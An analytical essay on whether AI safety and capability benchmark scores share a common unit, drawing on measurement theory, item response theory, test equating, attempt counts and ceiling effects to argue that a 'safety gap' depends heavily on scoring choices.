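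Suppose Iranmanesh and colleagues relaxed that limit from 2 to 3. Harm scores would probably rise a little, Capability scores would stay the same, and the gap would shrink. The Capability rubric would not need to change to keep the two scales consistent, so by the test of the two thermometers, they are separate scales that happen to use the same five numbers.

The Harm score is an average of two quite different scores. GPT-6.1-Sol gets 3.48 for physical harm, which covers dangers such as arrest and violence, and 2.68 for social harm, which includes treating an injustice as the user's personal problem. The gap would be 0.69 using only the physical harm score and 1.49 using only the social harm score.

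Even if a 3 for Capability did match a 3 for Harm, and so on for every level, the averages could still mislead, because nobody has shown that the levels are evenly spaced. Suppose two replies get 4 and 4 for Capability and 5 and 2 for Harm. Capability has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But if the top level is much better than the one below it and deserves a 9, Harm has the higher average, 5.5 against 4. Williams gives a similar example with ratings of life satisfaction, in which recoding four ordered answers makes a statistically insignificant difference between pet owners and other people highly significant.

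Iranmanesh and colleagues checked the judge against people from the regions concerned and found close agreement. That is good evidence that different judges apply the rubric in much the same way, but not about the size of the steps between scores. Similarly, two people who agree on which of two minerals is harder have not shown how much harder it is.

Comparing rubric scores by percentage requires an even stronger scale, one with a true zero. Iranmanesh and colleagues report that models score on average 24% lower on Capability than on Comprehension, which measures how well the model understood the user's situation. One small model, LFM2-24B, scores 1.51 on Capability and 2.11 on Comprehension, a drop of 28%. If the rubric had run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same answers would have scored 0.51 and 1.11, a drop of 54%.

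The results are informative even without this arithmetic. GPT-6.1-Sol has the widest gap between Capability and Harm, but it also has the highest average of all 15 models on both, so a reader who looked only at the gap might mistake the best model on each measure for the most worrying one. The four weakest models score higher on Harm than on Capability, and Iranmanesh and colleagues suggest that they often avoid dangerous advice by giving thin, generic answers. From Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, Capability rose by 0.71 while Harm fell by 0.09, so the advice became more practical but no safer, whether or not a point is the same size on both scales.

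### Position in a group

Researchers who want to compare scores from different tests often replace each score with the test-taker's position in a group. The two usual methods are percentiles and z-scores. A percentile is the share of the group that scored lower, so a model that beats 15 of 20 others is at the 75th percentile. A z-score counts how far a score is from the group's average, in standard deviations:

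$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

Here *x* is the model's score, *m* is the average of the group's scores, and *s* is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they are spread. A z-score of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the average.

These methods do solve part of the problem. A z-score comes out the same if someone adds 30 to every safety score or doubles them all. A percentile survives any change that keeps the order. "This model is at the 90th percentile for capability and the 60th for safety" is therefore meaningful in the technical sense even if both benchmarks are ordinal. (Subtracting one from the other is more doubtful. Stevens thought that even the ordinary rank correlation needs an interval scale, because it treats the step between any two neighboring ranks as equal.)

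The drawback is that a model's result now depends on which other models it is compared with. Comparing the model that scored 80 for capability and 60 for safety with two invented groups shows this.

| Group | Capability: average, spread | Safety: average, spread | z for capability | z for safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 60, 20 | 50, 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Newer models | 75, 5 | 65, 5 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

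A model can seem stronger on safety than on capability when compared with older models, but much weaker on safety than on capability when compared with newer ones. GPT-4o's actual scores show the same pattern. By perfect-answer rate and MMVet on the original items, GPT-4o ranks sixth for safety and eighth for capability among the 17 models that Wang and colleagues tested. Among the four closed models, it ranks last for safety and third for capability. The 0-to-1 rescaling in the Shanghai risk report has the same weakness, because the best and worst models in the group set the ends of the scale.

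Z-scores also can't show whether safety lags behind capability across AI as a whole. The average z-score in any group is zero for both safety and capability, so the average gap between them is zero too, even if every developer neglects safety to the same degree. Z-scores can still show which models lag behind their peers on safety.

### Objections to scale types

Many statisticians have rejected Stevens's rules, or at least the idea that a scale's type should decide which calculations are allowed. The best-known objection is a story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. As Velleman and Wilkinson retell it, a professor sells football numbers to students, and the first-years complain that theirs are unusually low. The professor protests that football numbers are only labels. The statistician he consults averages them anyway, remarking that "the numbers don't know where they came from", and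 the calculation answers the complaint.

Lord was really defending test scores. *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, which tells the same story, argues against the view that such scores are at best ordinal and that their averages therefore prove nothing. Benchmark scores are test scores, so the objection to averaging applies to them directly.

Edward Bennett, in a letter printed with *Further Comment on "Football Numbers"*, replied that the students had given the numbers a new meaning. They were arguing about high and low numbers, no longer about who was who on the field, and for that question the numbers were more than labels. This seems right, and it shows that a defender of the gap would have to explain how the scores bear on the question in dispute. The statistician could average the shirt numbers because the dispute was about the numbers themselves. Likewise, anyone may subtract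 60 from 80 if the question is about shares of items, but the dispute about balance is over something else.

Velleman and Wilkinson argue that scale type depends on the question and on what else one knows. At a reception where guests received numbered tickets as they arrived, ticket 126 won the raffle. One guest checked whether it was hers, using the number as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. Velleman and Wilkinson also borrow the statistician John Tukey's argument that real instruments always have small errors, so no real scale is perfectly even, and treating every imperfect scale as merely ordinal would throw away good information.

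Those are good reasons not to ban averages of benchmark scores, and Stevens himself conceded that breaking his rules often leads to "fruitful results". But Velleman and Wilkinson recommend that analysts who have reached a conclusion check whether the data could plausibly have the kind of scale that conclusion requires. The conclusion that a model has less safety than capability requires a common unit. When the same model's safety score can be 40 or 71 depending on the marking rule, the problem is much larger than the small errors Tukey had in mind.

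The gap between capability and safety scores might still be fruitful in Stevens's sense. If models with larger gaps later caused more harm, the gap would be a useful warning whatever its scale type. But someone testing this would estimate the weight of each score from the data, and the best predictor might be capability minus three times safety. Plain subtraction assumes without testing that the weights are equal.

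Williams objects that a researcher may not care whether a result would hold under an outlandish recoding of the scores. That is reasonable when everyone accepts one way of scoring the answers. With safety benchmarks, though, the alternatives are not outlandish, because researchers already publish both perfect-answer rates and degrees of harm, and success rates for both one attempt and 100.

### Whether safety is a quantity at all

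More radically, the psychologist Joel Michell argues that whether an attribute is a quantity is a factual question, and that psychologists have usually assumed the answer. He relies on what Williams calls the classical theory of measurement, in which measuring something means finding how many times it contains a unit of the same kind. If three identical pens laid end to end are as long as a rolling pin, the rolling pin is three pens long. Only some attributes have a structure that allows this, and on this view putting things in order isn't measurement.

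In a related criticism, Thomas (2019) argues in *Mathematization, Not Measurement* that Stevens redefined measurement so that psychologists could apply mathematics to data that were often only ordinal. Under a definition that broad, any benchmark with a scoring rule measures something.

Williams gives the example of two people with IQ scores of 100 and 120. The second may have more general knowledge, or may have learned to remember long numbers by splitting them into chunks. Those are different skills, and not obviously different amounts of the same thing. The example carries over easily to AI. A model may go from 70 to 80 on a safety benchmark because its developer taught it to refuse requests about explosives, and from 80 to 90 because it stopped complying with harmful requests disguised as fiction. Both gains are 10 points, but it is hard to say what would make them equal amounts of safety.

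Some theorists think this kind of doubt goes too far. *Representational measurement theory*, a handbook chapter, agrees with earlier critics that models of measurement from physics mostly didn't suit psychology, but rejects their conclusion that sound psychological measurement is impossible. Stevens had already pointed out that one can make a full set of standard weights without putting two of them in the same pan. Combining objects, such as by laying them end to end, is therefore only one way to establish a unit.

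One of them, conjoint measurement, could in principle work for resistance to attack. Suppose the weaker of two attacks succeeds 30% of the time against model A, and the stronger one succeeds 30% of the time against model B. B's extra resistance then offsets the stronger attack's extra strength. If the weaker attack succeeds 12% of the time against B, and the stronger one 12% of the time against model C, then C's extra resistance over B offsets the same difference in strength. The step in resistance from A to B therefore equals the step from B to C. This reasoning relies only on matching success rates, so it doesn't assume that every percentage point represents the same amount of resistance. It holds only if the pattern is consistent across many models and attacks, which researchers could check.

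If it did hold, safety researchers would have a real unit, roughly "as much resistance as it takes to cancel this improvement in the attack". That unit would not measure mathematical or medical ability. Meeting Michell's challenge for each attribute would give two good scales with different units, like kilograms and inches.

A more modest reply is that a hospital wanting to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice can count the dangerous replies without a theory of safety as a quantity. A failure rate of 3% on a representative sample of patients' questions is useful because it refers to replies, not to an underlying amount of safety.

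### Having no common unit and being incomparable

People can still weigh safety against capability without a common unit. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability, which people often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. They are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison between them holds.

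Chang uses an example about artists to show that things can be comparable even if they share no common unit. No unit of creativity covers both music and painting, yet Mozart was plainly more creative than a talentless painter. Since that comparison is possible, the difference between the two arts can't by itself be what makes it difficult to compare Mozart with Michelangelo.

A laboratory might have to choose between an AI model that is excellent at chemistry but explains nerve agents to anyone who asks, and one that is slightly worse at chemistry but never explains them. It can choose the second without knowing how many points on a chemistry benchmark equal one point on a refusal benchmark.

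A hospital choosing between two models may find that one makes better diagnoses, the other is more careful with patients' data, and neither seems the better purchase. If the models were exactly equal, a tiny improvement in the first one's diagnoses should make it the better choice, but often it wouldn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". The hospital can still compare the models and choose reasonably, but giving each a single number would suggest more precision than the comparison has.

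Chang also holds that every comparison must be made in terms of some consideration, such as creativity when comparing Mozart with another artist. "This model has more capability than safety" leaves that consideration out. A claim that includes it is "This model knows enough to help a beginner make a toxin, and it refuses too rarely for public release", which a person can defend or dispute without a common unit.

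## How item difficulty sets the size of a gap

Suppose a model refuses 850 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a safety benchmark, for a score of 85. Every model on the market refuses the same 500 requests, so the benchmark's makers drop them to save money. The model refuses 350 of the 500 that remain, and its score is now 70. If its capability score is 90, the gap between the two scores has grown from 5 points to 20, though the model hasn't changed.

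Researchers do remove such items, usually because the items don't help distinguish one model from another. Land and Bikel (*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 2026) left out 1,685 items, or 8% of their collection, because every chatbot they tested gave the same answer. Most were ones that all the models got right, and a large share came from safety sections.

A pass rate therefore depends on both the model and the items. The second premise is that the safety and capability items are equally hard, or that someone has corrected for the difference.

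### Separating the model from the items

Educational testers have worked on this problem for decades, because students who take different exams need comparable grades. One of their main tools is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that separate how hard an item is from how much of the trait a test-taker has. The two-parameter version gives the chance that a test-taker passes an item as

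$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

- *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's level on a latent trait, meaning an unobserved property that testers infer from the pattern of passes and failures.
- *b* is the item's difficulty. A test-taker whose *θ* equals *b* has a 50% chance of passing.
- *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises as *θ* moves past *b*.
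- *σ* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this equation to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. They treated each model as a test-taker and each safe reply as a correct answer.

Take a model with *θ* = 1 for both capability and safety, and items with *a* = 1. Its expected score depends on the difficulty of the items:

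| Difficulty, *b* | *θ* − *b* | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | −2 | 12% |

If every capability item has difficulty 0 and every safety item has difficulty 2, the model scores 73% for capability and 27% for safety. Swapping the difficulties changes the gap from 46 points to −46. The model has the same *θ* on both traits in both cases, so the choice of items produces the whole gap.

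The gap also depends on the items' discrimination, *a*. If *a* is 2 for all the items, the scores become 88% and 12%, and the gap grows to 76 points. If *a* is 0.5, the scores become 62% and 38%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points.

Item difficulty also affects which score seems to rise faster. Suppose the next version of the model gains one unit on each trait, from *θ* = 1 to *θ* = 2. With *a* = 1 and the original difficulties, its capability score rises by 15 points, from 73% to 88%, and its safety score rises by 23 points, from 27% to 50%, so safety seems to be catching up. But if a weaker model goes from *θ* = −1 to *θ* = 0 on each trait, its capability score rises by 23 points and its safety score by only 7, so safety seems to be falling behind.

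Some items look hard because they are marked incorrectly. An exam question with the wrong answer in the key looks very hard because the best students miss it. Land and Bikel used an extended version of the equation to search for such items in seven benchmarks. A language model acting as referee judged 95% of their 200 most suspicious items to be mislabeled. Similarly, a judge that marks down good refusals would make a safety benchmark look harder than it is.

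### Why equal values of theta don't mean equal amounts

IRT solves the difficulty problem within a single trait. Once testers have estimated how hard each item is, they can compare two models that answered different items, which they can't do with raw pass rates. IRT doesn't justify subtracting a model's *θ* for safety from its *θ* for capability, because safety and capability are different traits.

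The equation uses only *a* and the difference between *θ* and *b*. A model at *θ* = 1 has a 27% chance of passing an item with *b* = 2 and *a* = 1. Adding 3 to both *θ* and *b* leaves the chance at 27%, and so does doubling them both and halving *a*. Researchers can't tell from any set of answers which version is right, so they have to choose the scale's zero and unit by convention. Land and Bikel pull the average *θ* of the models they tested to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fit each benchmark separately, each time assuming that the models' levels follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

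Under these conventions, a *θ* of 1 for either safety or capability means a model is roughly one standard deviation above the average of the tested models on that trait. This is close to a z-score, so it depends on which models are in the group. Adding 5 to every *θ* and every *b* on the safety side would not change the replies the equation predicts, but it would make nearly every model seem safer than it is capable.

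The comparison group can vary even within one study. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the equation to six safety benchmarks, using 82 models for AIR-Bench 2024 but only 29 for SafetyBench. A *θ* of 1 is therefore relative to a different group of models on each of these two benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the estimated difficulties are specific to the models tested and aren't intrinsic to the items.

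Safety scoring can also reverse an item's difficulty. On the biology part of WMDP, a right answer counts as unsafe, so a question that most models answer correctly is a difficult safety item.

Fitting all the safety and capability items together would not avoid the problem. If researchers gave each model a single *θ*, all the items would be on one scale, but each model would have only one score, so there would be no gap to calculate. If they gave each model a separate *θ* for each trait, they would again have to choose a zero and a unit for each.

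There is also some doubt about whether steps in *θ* are equal even within one trait. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a handbook chapter on test scores, explains that the case for equal steps is strongest when all items have the same discrimination. That version of IRT has a close relationship to conjoint measurement, the method of building a unit by finding differences that offset each other. When discriminations differ, the items may not even have a fixed order of difficulty. Compare one item with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0 to another with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5:

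| Model's *θ* | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 5% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% |

The second item is harder for the weaker model, and the first is harder for the stronger model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the assumption that items discriminate equally and rejected it for all eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark.

### What it takes to link two tests

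Testing companies distinguish between several kinds of conversion from one test's scores to another's. The strongest is equating, which corrects for small differences in difficulty between versions of the same exam. After equating, a score from the March version can replace a score from the May version for any purpose. In *Linking and Equating*, Holland and Dorans (2006) listed the requirements for equating, and Moses gives an updated list of six. The table applies these six to MMLU and HarmBench.

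| Requirement for equating | MMLU and HarmBench |
|---|---|
| Both tests measure the same construct, or concept | No, one tests knowledge and the other mainly refusal |
| Testers give and score both tests in the same way | No, one has an answer key and the other a judge |
| Both tests are highly and equally reliable | Researchers could check |
| Test-takers at every level have no reason to prefer one test | No, a knowledgeable model that never refuses would do much better on MMLU |
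| The conversion is the same for every subgroup | Unlikely for tests of different things |
| Converting a score there and back returns the original score | Yes, with a suitable formula |

Moses describes these requirements as ideals that real exams rarely meet in full. Two versions of a mathematics exam may fall slightly short of them, but a knowledge test and a refusal test do not meet even the first.

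Concordance is a weaker kind of link, used for tests that are similar but not the same. The best-known example links two American college admissions tests, the SAT (scored from 400 to 1600) and the ACT (scored from 1 to 36). According to ACT (2018), the two measure "similar but not identical content and skills", and the 2018 conversion tables are based on the scores of nearly 600,000 students who took both.

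The tables pair ACT and SAT scores by rank. If the same share of students score below 27 on the ACT as below 1280 on the SAT, the tables pair 27 with 1280. College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison* says to interpret paired scores as having the same rank within a group of students, and warns that they don't perfectly predict a student's score on the other test.

A simpler method matches only the averages and standard deviations:

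$$y = m_Y + \frac{s_Y}{s_X}\,(x - m_X)$$

Here *x* is a score on the first test, *y* is its equivalent on the second, and *m* and *s* are each test's average and standard deviation. Suppose a group of models averages 70 for capability, with a standard deviation of 10, and 50 for safety, with a standard deviation of 20. A capability score of 80 then converts to a safety score of 50 + 2 × 10 = 70. A model that scores 80 for capability and 70 for safety has a raw gap of 10 points but no gap after conversion. A model with average scores on both tests also has no gap after conversion, since the method assumes that average capability matches average safety.

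Even for two admissions tests, the right score conversion depends on who took them. Moses notes that women and men need different tables for converting one combined ACT score to the old SAT total for verbal and mathematics, mainly because mathematics made up a quarter of the ACT score and half of the SAT score. Safety and capability benchmarks have much less in common, so a table based on one developer's models might be quite wrong for another's.

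Moses has a separate category, battery scaling, for tests that measure different constructs in the same population. Testers give each test a scale of the same form, so that a student can see, for example, that she ranks higher among other students in reading than in mathematics. Battery scaling is the closest match for comparing safety and capability scores, but like a z-score, a battery-scaled score shows only how a model compares with other models.

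### One scale for many capability benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, all of them measuring capability, into a single scale. It uses the same equation, with a whole benchmark in place of each item. The work is the basis for the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

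The method relies on models that have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 73% on benchmark X and 27% on benchmark Y, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1 (a benchmark's slope corresponds to *a*). A is one unit above X's difficulty and one unit below Y's, so Y must be two units harder than X. Model B has been tested only on Y, where it scores 50%. B is therefore one unit more capable than A and should score about 88% on X.

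A's scores on the two benchmarks are 46 points apart, like the safety and capability scores in the earlier example. The gap could equally well mean that Y is a harder test or that A is unbalanced. Ho and colleagues would conclude that Y is harder, because they assume that both benchmarks measure the same underlying capability. Someone who sees the same gap between a capability benchmark and a safety benchmark and concludes that safety is lagging assumes instead that the tests are equally hard and the model's two traits differ.

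Difficulty alone doesn't determine how large a gap to expect either. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same estimated difficulty but different slopes.

| Model's index value | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model at 140 would score 14 points higher on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 would score 13 points higher on ARC-AGI. Balancing two tests for difficulty therefore removes the gap only for models near the level where the tests were balanced.

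The index's zero and unit are also set by convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says in its *FAQ* that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". But it considers differences between models meaningful, and thinks a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted while Gemini models did better. The single scale is still useful because it predicts most scores fairly well, accounting on average for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

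Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall index of 160. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using these indices to compare long-term progress in different fields, because the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace. The indices therefore can't show whether mathematics or programming has improved faster, and a safety index built the same way couldn't show whether safety has kept up with capability.

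### What a safety index would need

A safety index would need many models tested on the same safety benchmarks. This is already feasible, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete replies from 169 models on all eight of their benchmarks. The benchmarks would also have to measure roughly a single trait. In that study, one safety score couldn't summarize all eight, so researchers might need several indices.

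One shortcut would be to build a safety index the way Epoch AI built its cybersecurity index. Epoch AI's general collection had almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 and fitted all the benchmarks together. With safety benchmarks added instead, a model might get 155 overall and 140 for safety, meaning that it does as well on safety tests as expected of a model with an overall index of 140. That would make sense only if safety scores usually rise with capability. If models at 140 and 155 typically refuse equally often, a model's refusal rate can't be used to decide which of those values it should get.

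Linking safety and capability tests through shared questions wouldn't work well either. Exam boards often put the same questions in two versions of an exam and use them to compare the groups that took each version. WMDP questions come closest to being shared between safety and capability tests, but a right answer would raise the capability score and lower the safety score.

Researchers could make the numbers easier to interpret by tying the scale to something outside the tests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts Epoch AI's index with the time horizon developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Epoch AI gives up this kind of interpretation so that it can combine many benchmarks. But Ho and colleagues connected the two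 measures, finding that each additional unit on their original scale corresponded to a time horizon about 40 times as long. This relationship explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

A safety counterpart might be the number of hours a skilled attacker needs to get a harmful answer. This would give safety scores a real meaning and put both scales in hours. But a model that can do ten-hour programming tasks and resist attackers for ten hours wouldn't be balanced in any obvious sense, because the two scales measure different things.

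### How hard the tester tries

A safety index would also have to hold constant how hard testers try to break the model. If a model refuses 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of withstanding all *n* attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 attempts.

| Refuses a single attempt | Withstands 10 attempts | Withstands 100 attempts | Withstands 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
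| 90% | 35% | less than 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the model that refuses 99% of single attempts has a capability score of 90, its gap is −9 points when the tester tries once and 53 points when the tester tries 100 times. Under IRT with *a* = 1, going from one attempt to 100 makes the item about five units harder. In the earlier example, a difference of only two units produced a gap of 46 points.

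Real attempts usually aren't independent. At one extreme, if a model always complied with 1% of requests and never with the rest, its score would stay at 99% after 100 attempts at each request. Claude Opus 4.5 may fall between this extreme and independence. Its score for a single attempt in Ulurmak and Kurban's table is 0.95, which 100 independent attempts would have reduced to less than 0.01, but its reported score for 100 attempts is 0.37 (though the two reported scores may not come from matching tests). An attacker who learns from each failure could also succeed more often than independent attempts would suggest.

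If testers give credit for any success, extra attempts raise the capability score and lower the safety score, which widens the gap between them. For example, a model that solves a problem on 1% of tries will solve it at least once in 100 independent tries about 63% of the time.

Having testers try as hard as real attackers do would be a good way to estimate risk, but the right number of attempts would depend on who might attack the model and what they want. A bored teenager may give up after three tries, while a criminal group can automate thousands. The same model would have a different safety score in each case, with no change in its capability.

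### The same requests, rewritten

Small changes to the items can also alter difficulty. Wang and colleagues rewrote the items in two safety benchmarks and two capability benchmarks, using a checking program to confirm that each new item kept the meaning of the old one. GPT-4o's rate of perfect answers on MLLMGuard, a safety benchmark, fell from 40.4% to 24.7%, while its score on MMBench, a capability benchmark, fell only from 83.4% to 81.8%. The gap between the two scores grew from 43 points to 57.

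Averaging the falls for all 17 models shows how much the result depends on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Type | Average fall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MLLMGuard, perfect answers | Safety | 8.0 |
| VLSBench, safe replies | Safety | 3.3 |
| MMVet | Capability | 3.0 |
| MMBench | Capability | 2.4 |

On MLLMGuard, safety scores fell about three times as much as capability scores. On VLSBench, they fell only slightly more than capability scores, but 13 of the 17 models had started below 15% and could not fall much. Because Wang and colleagues chose the rewriting methods for their effect on safety, the larger fall on MLLMGuard is weak evidence that safety is more fragile than capability. It does show that testers can change the gap a great deal by rewriting items that still ask for essentially the same things.

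The size of the gap also depends on the type of rewriting. Wang and colleagues tried 15 kinds on one model, InternVL-Chat-V1.5. Its perfect-answer rate was 40.2% on the original items and between 17.1% and 36.5% on the rewritten versions. Subtracting the rates for the rewritten versions from the model's original MMBench score of 82.2% would give gaps of 46 to 65 points.

It would be hard to correct for this by estimating how much harder the rewritten test was and adding points back, because the rewriting made the test harder by different amounts for different models. GPT-4o and InternVL-Chat-V1.5 began with almost the same perfect-answer rate, but in the main experiment GPT-4o lost 15.7 points and InternVL-Chat-V1.5 lost 10.9. The rewriting also changed the models' order, with GPT-4o dropping from sixth to eleventh of the 17, so even a comparison of ranks can depend on how testers word the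 requests.

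## Ceilings, floors and scores earned by constant answers

A model that answers 98% of a test's questions correctly can gain at most 2 percentage points on it, however much the model improves. Testers call this a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that weak and very weak models all score close to zero. The third premise is that neither effect distorts either score.

If a developer halves a model's failures on both kinds of test, a capability score of 90 rises to 95 and a safety score of 60 rises to 80. The proportional reduction in failures is the same, but the gap between the scores shrinks from 30 points to 15, so safety seems to be catching up.

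Ceilings can also change a gap when the model stays the same. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of capability tests, to a harder set of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest on the old index, and scores 20 points higher on the new one. Some of that increase may come from the new subjects, but removing easy items is enough to widen a difference between scores. One of the new tests, CritPt v2, started as 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%. If both models can solve all 30 of the easier questions, they would be only about 15 points apart on the full set, compared with 27 on the hard one. Astra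 would score 84% on the full set, so with a safety score of 80 it would have a gap of 4 points on the full set and −8 on the hard one.

### Counting in log-odds

One way to reduce the distortion is to convert scores to log-odds. The odds of passing are the number of passes for each failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A pass rate of 50% has log-odds of 0. A one-point change in the pass rate changes the log-odds much more near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

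| Change in score | Points | Log-odds | Failures per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 | 500 to 400 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 0.81 | 200 to 100 |
| 95% to 99% | 4 | 1.65 | 50 to 10 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 2.31 | 10 to 1 |

Log-odds better describe how much rarer failures have become. They also fit item response theory. If all items on a test are equally hard and equally discriminating, a model's log-odds of passing are *a*(*θ* − *b*), so equal gains in the trait produce equal steps in log-odds anywhere on the scale. Real items vary, so this holds only roughly.

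Percentage points are better for counting harm. Over a million requests, raising a score from 50% to 60% prevents 100,000 failures, while raising it from 95% to 99% prevents 40,000.

Log-odds still don't give safety and capability a common unit. The log-odds, *a*(*θ* − *b*), depend on the items' difficulty and discrimination as well as on the model, so harder items lower them just as they lower the percentage. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores, tries log-odds among other transformations because log-odds spread out scores that cluster near 0 and 100. It then rescales each benchmark separately to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

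Even when scores are measured in log-odds, a harder test doesn't lower every model's score by the same amount. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models offer useful help beyond what a user asked for, compares log-odds across three stages of unequal difficulty. The drop between the last two stages varied considerably across models, with a standard deviation of 0.76.

A perfect score causes another problem because its log-odds are infinite. *ProactBench* avoids this by smoothing the counts. A simple form of smoothing adds one pass and one failure to every result. A perfect score then has log-odds of 4.6 on a 100-item test and 6.9 on a 1,000-item test, a difference due entirely to the length of the test.

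### Safety tests that nearly every model passes

HELM Safety includes four datasets of harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues examined the results of 81 models and found average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on three of the datasets: SimpleSafetyTests, the harmful half of XSTest, and a set of attack prompts from Anthropic. The average on the fourth, HarmBench, was 0.67. HELM's own scores would be at least as close to the ceiling, because they allow partial credit.

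Whether a typical model seems to lag on safety therefore depends largely on the choice of dataset. A model with these average pass rates and a capability score of 80 would score 12 to 14 points higher on safety than on capability with any of the three easy datasets, but 13 points lower with HarmBench.

The ceiling also affects the overall HELM Safety score, which averages five benchmarks. If the average model got a perfect score on all three easy datasets, its overall score would rise by at most about 0.05. Most of the differences between models on harmful requests must therefore come from HarmBench, which mixes several kinds of behavior and still separates models clearly. Closed models average 0.776 on it, and models with downloadable weights average 0.507.

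Stewart and colleagues note that the three datasets are saturated only for this group of models and may still measure weaker ones well. The scoring method in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) could delay saturation a little. It replaces the percentage correct with an ability estimate from item response theory, which makes better use of the hard items. But no scoring method can separate models on items that all of them pass.

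### Which capability tests are saturated

Capability benchmarks have the same problem. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if its best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the best models are bunched together at a lower level, they call it stagnation, since better models may still pull apart. Their saturation index is

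$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

where *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. An index near 1 means that the top five models are too close to tell apart. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

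These counts depend heavily on how one estimates the error. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate. If the top model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on 1,000 items, their index is 0.89, which is high. Using all 1,000 items would give 0.03, which is low. When they tried the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it really measures how closely the top scores are bunched, and it would be high for five models bunched around 40%.

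In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) judged GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to be saturated and dropped it from its index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it as a "legacy" test, along with MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. The label doesn't prove that a test is saturated, because testers also retire tests for other reasons. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company had concluded by the end of 2025 that public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated".

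Even careful estimates become very imprecise near a benchmark's ceiling. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes this imprecision to the model being able to complete nearly all the tasks in the set.

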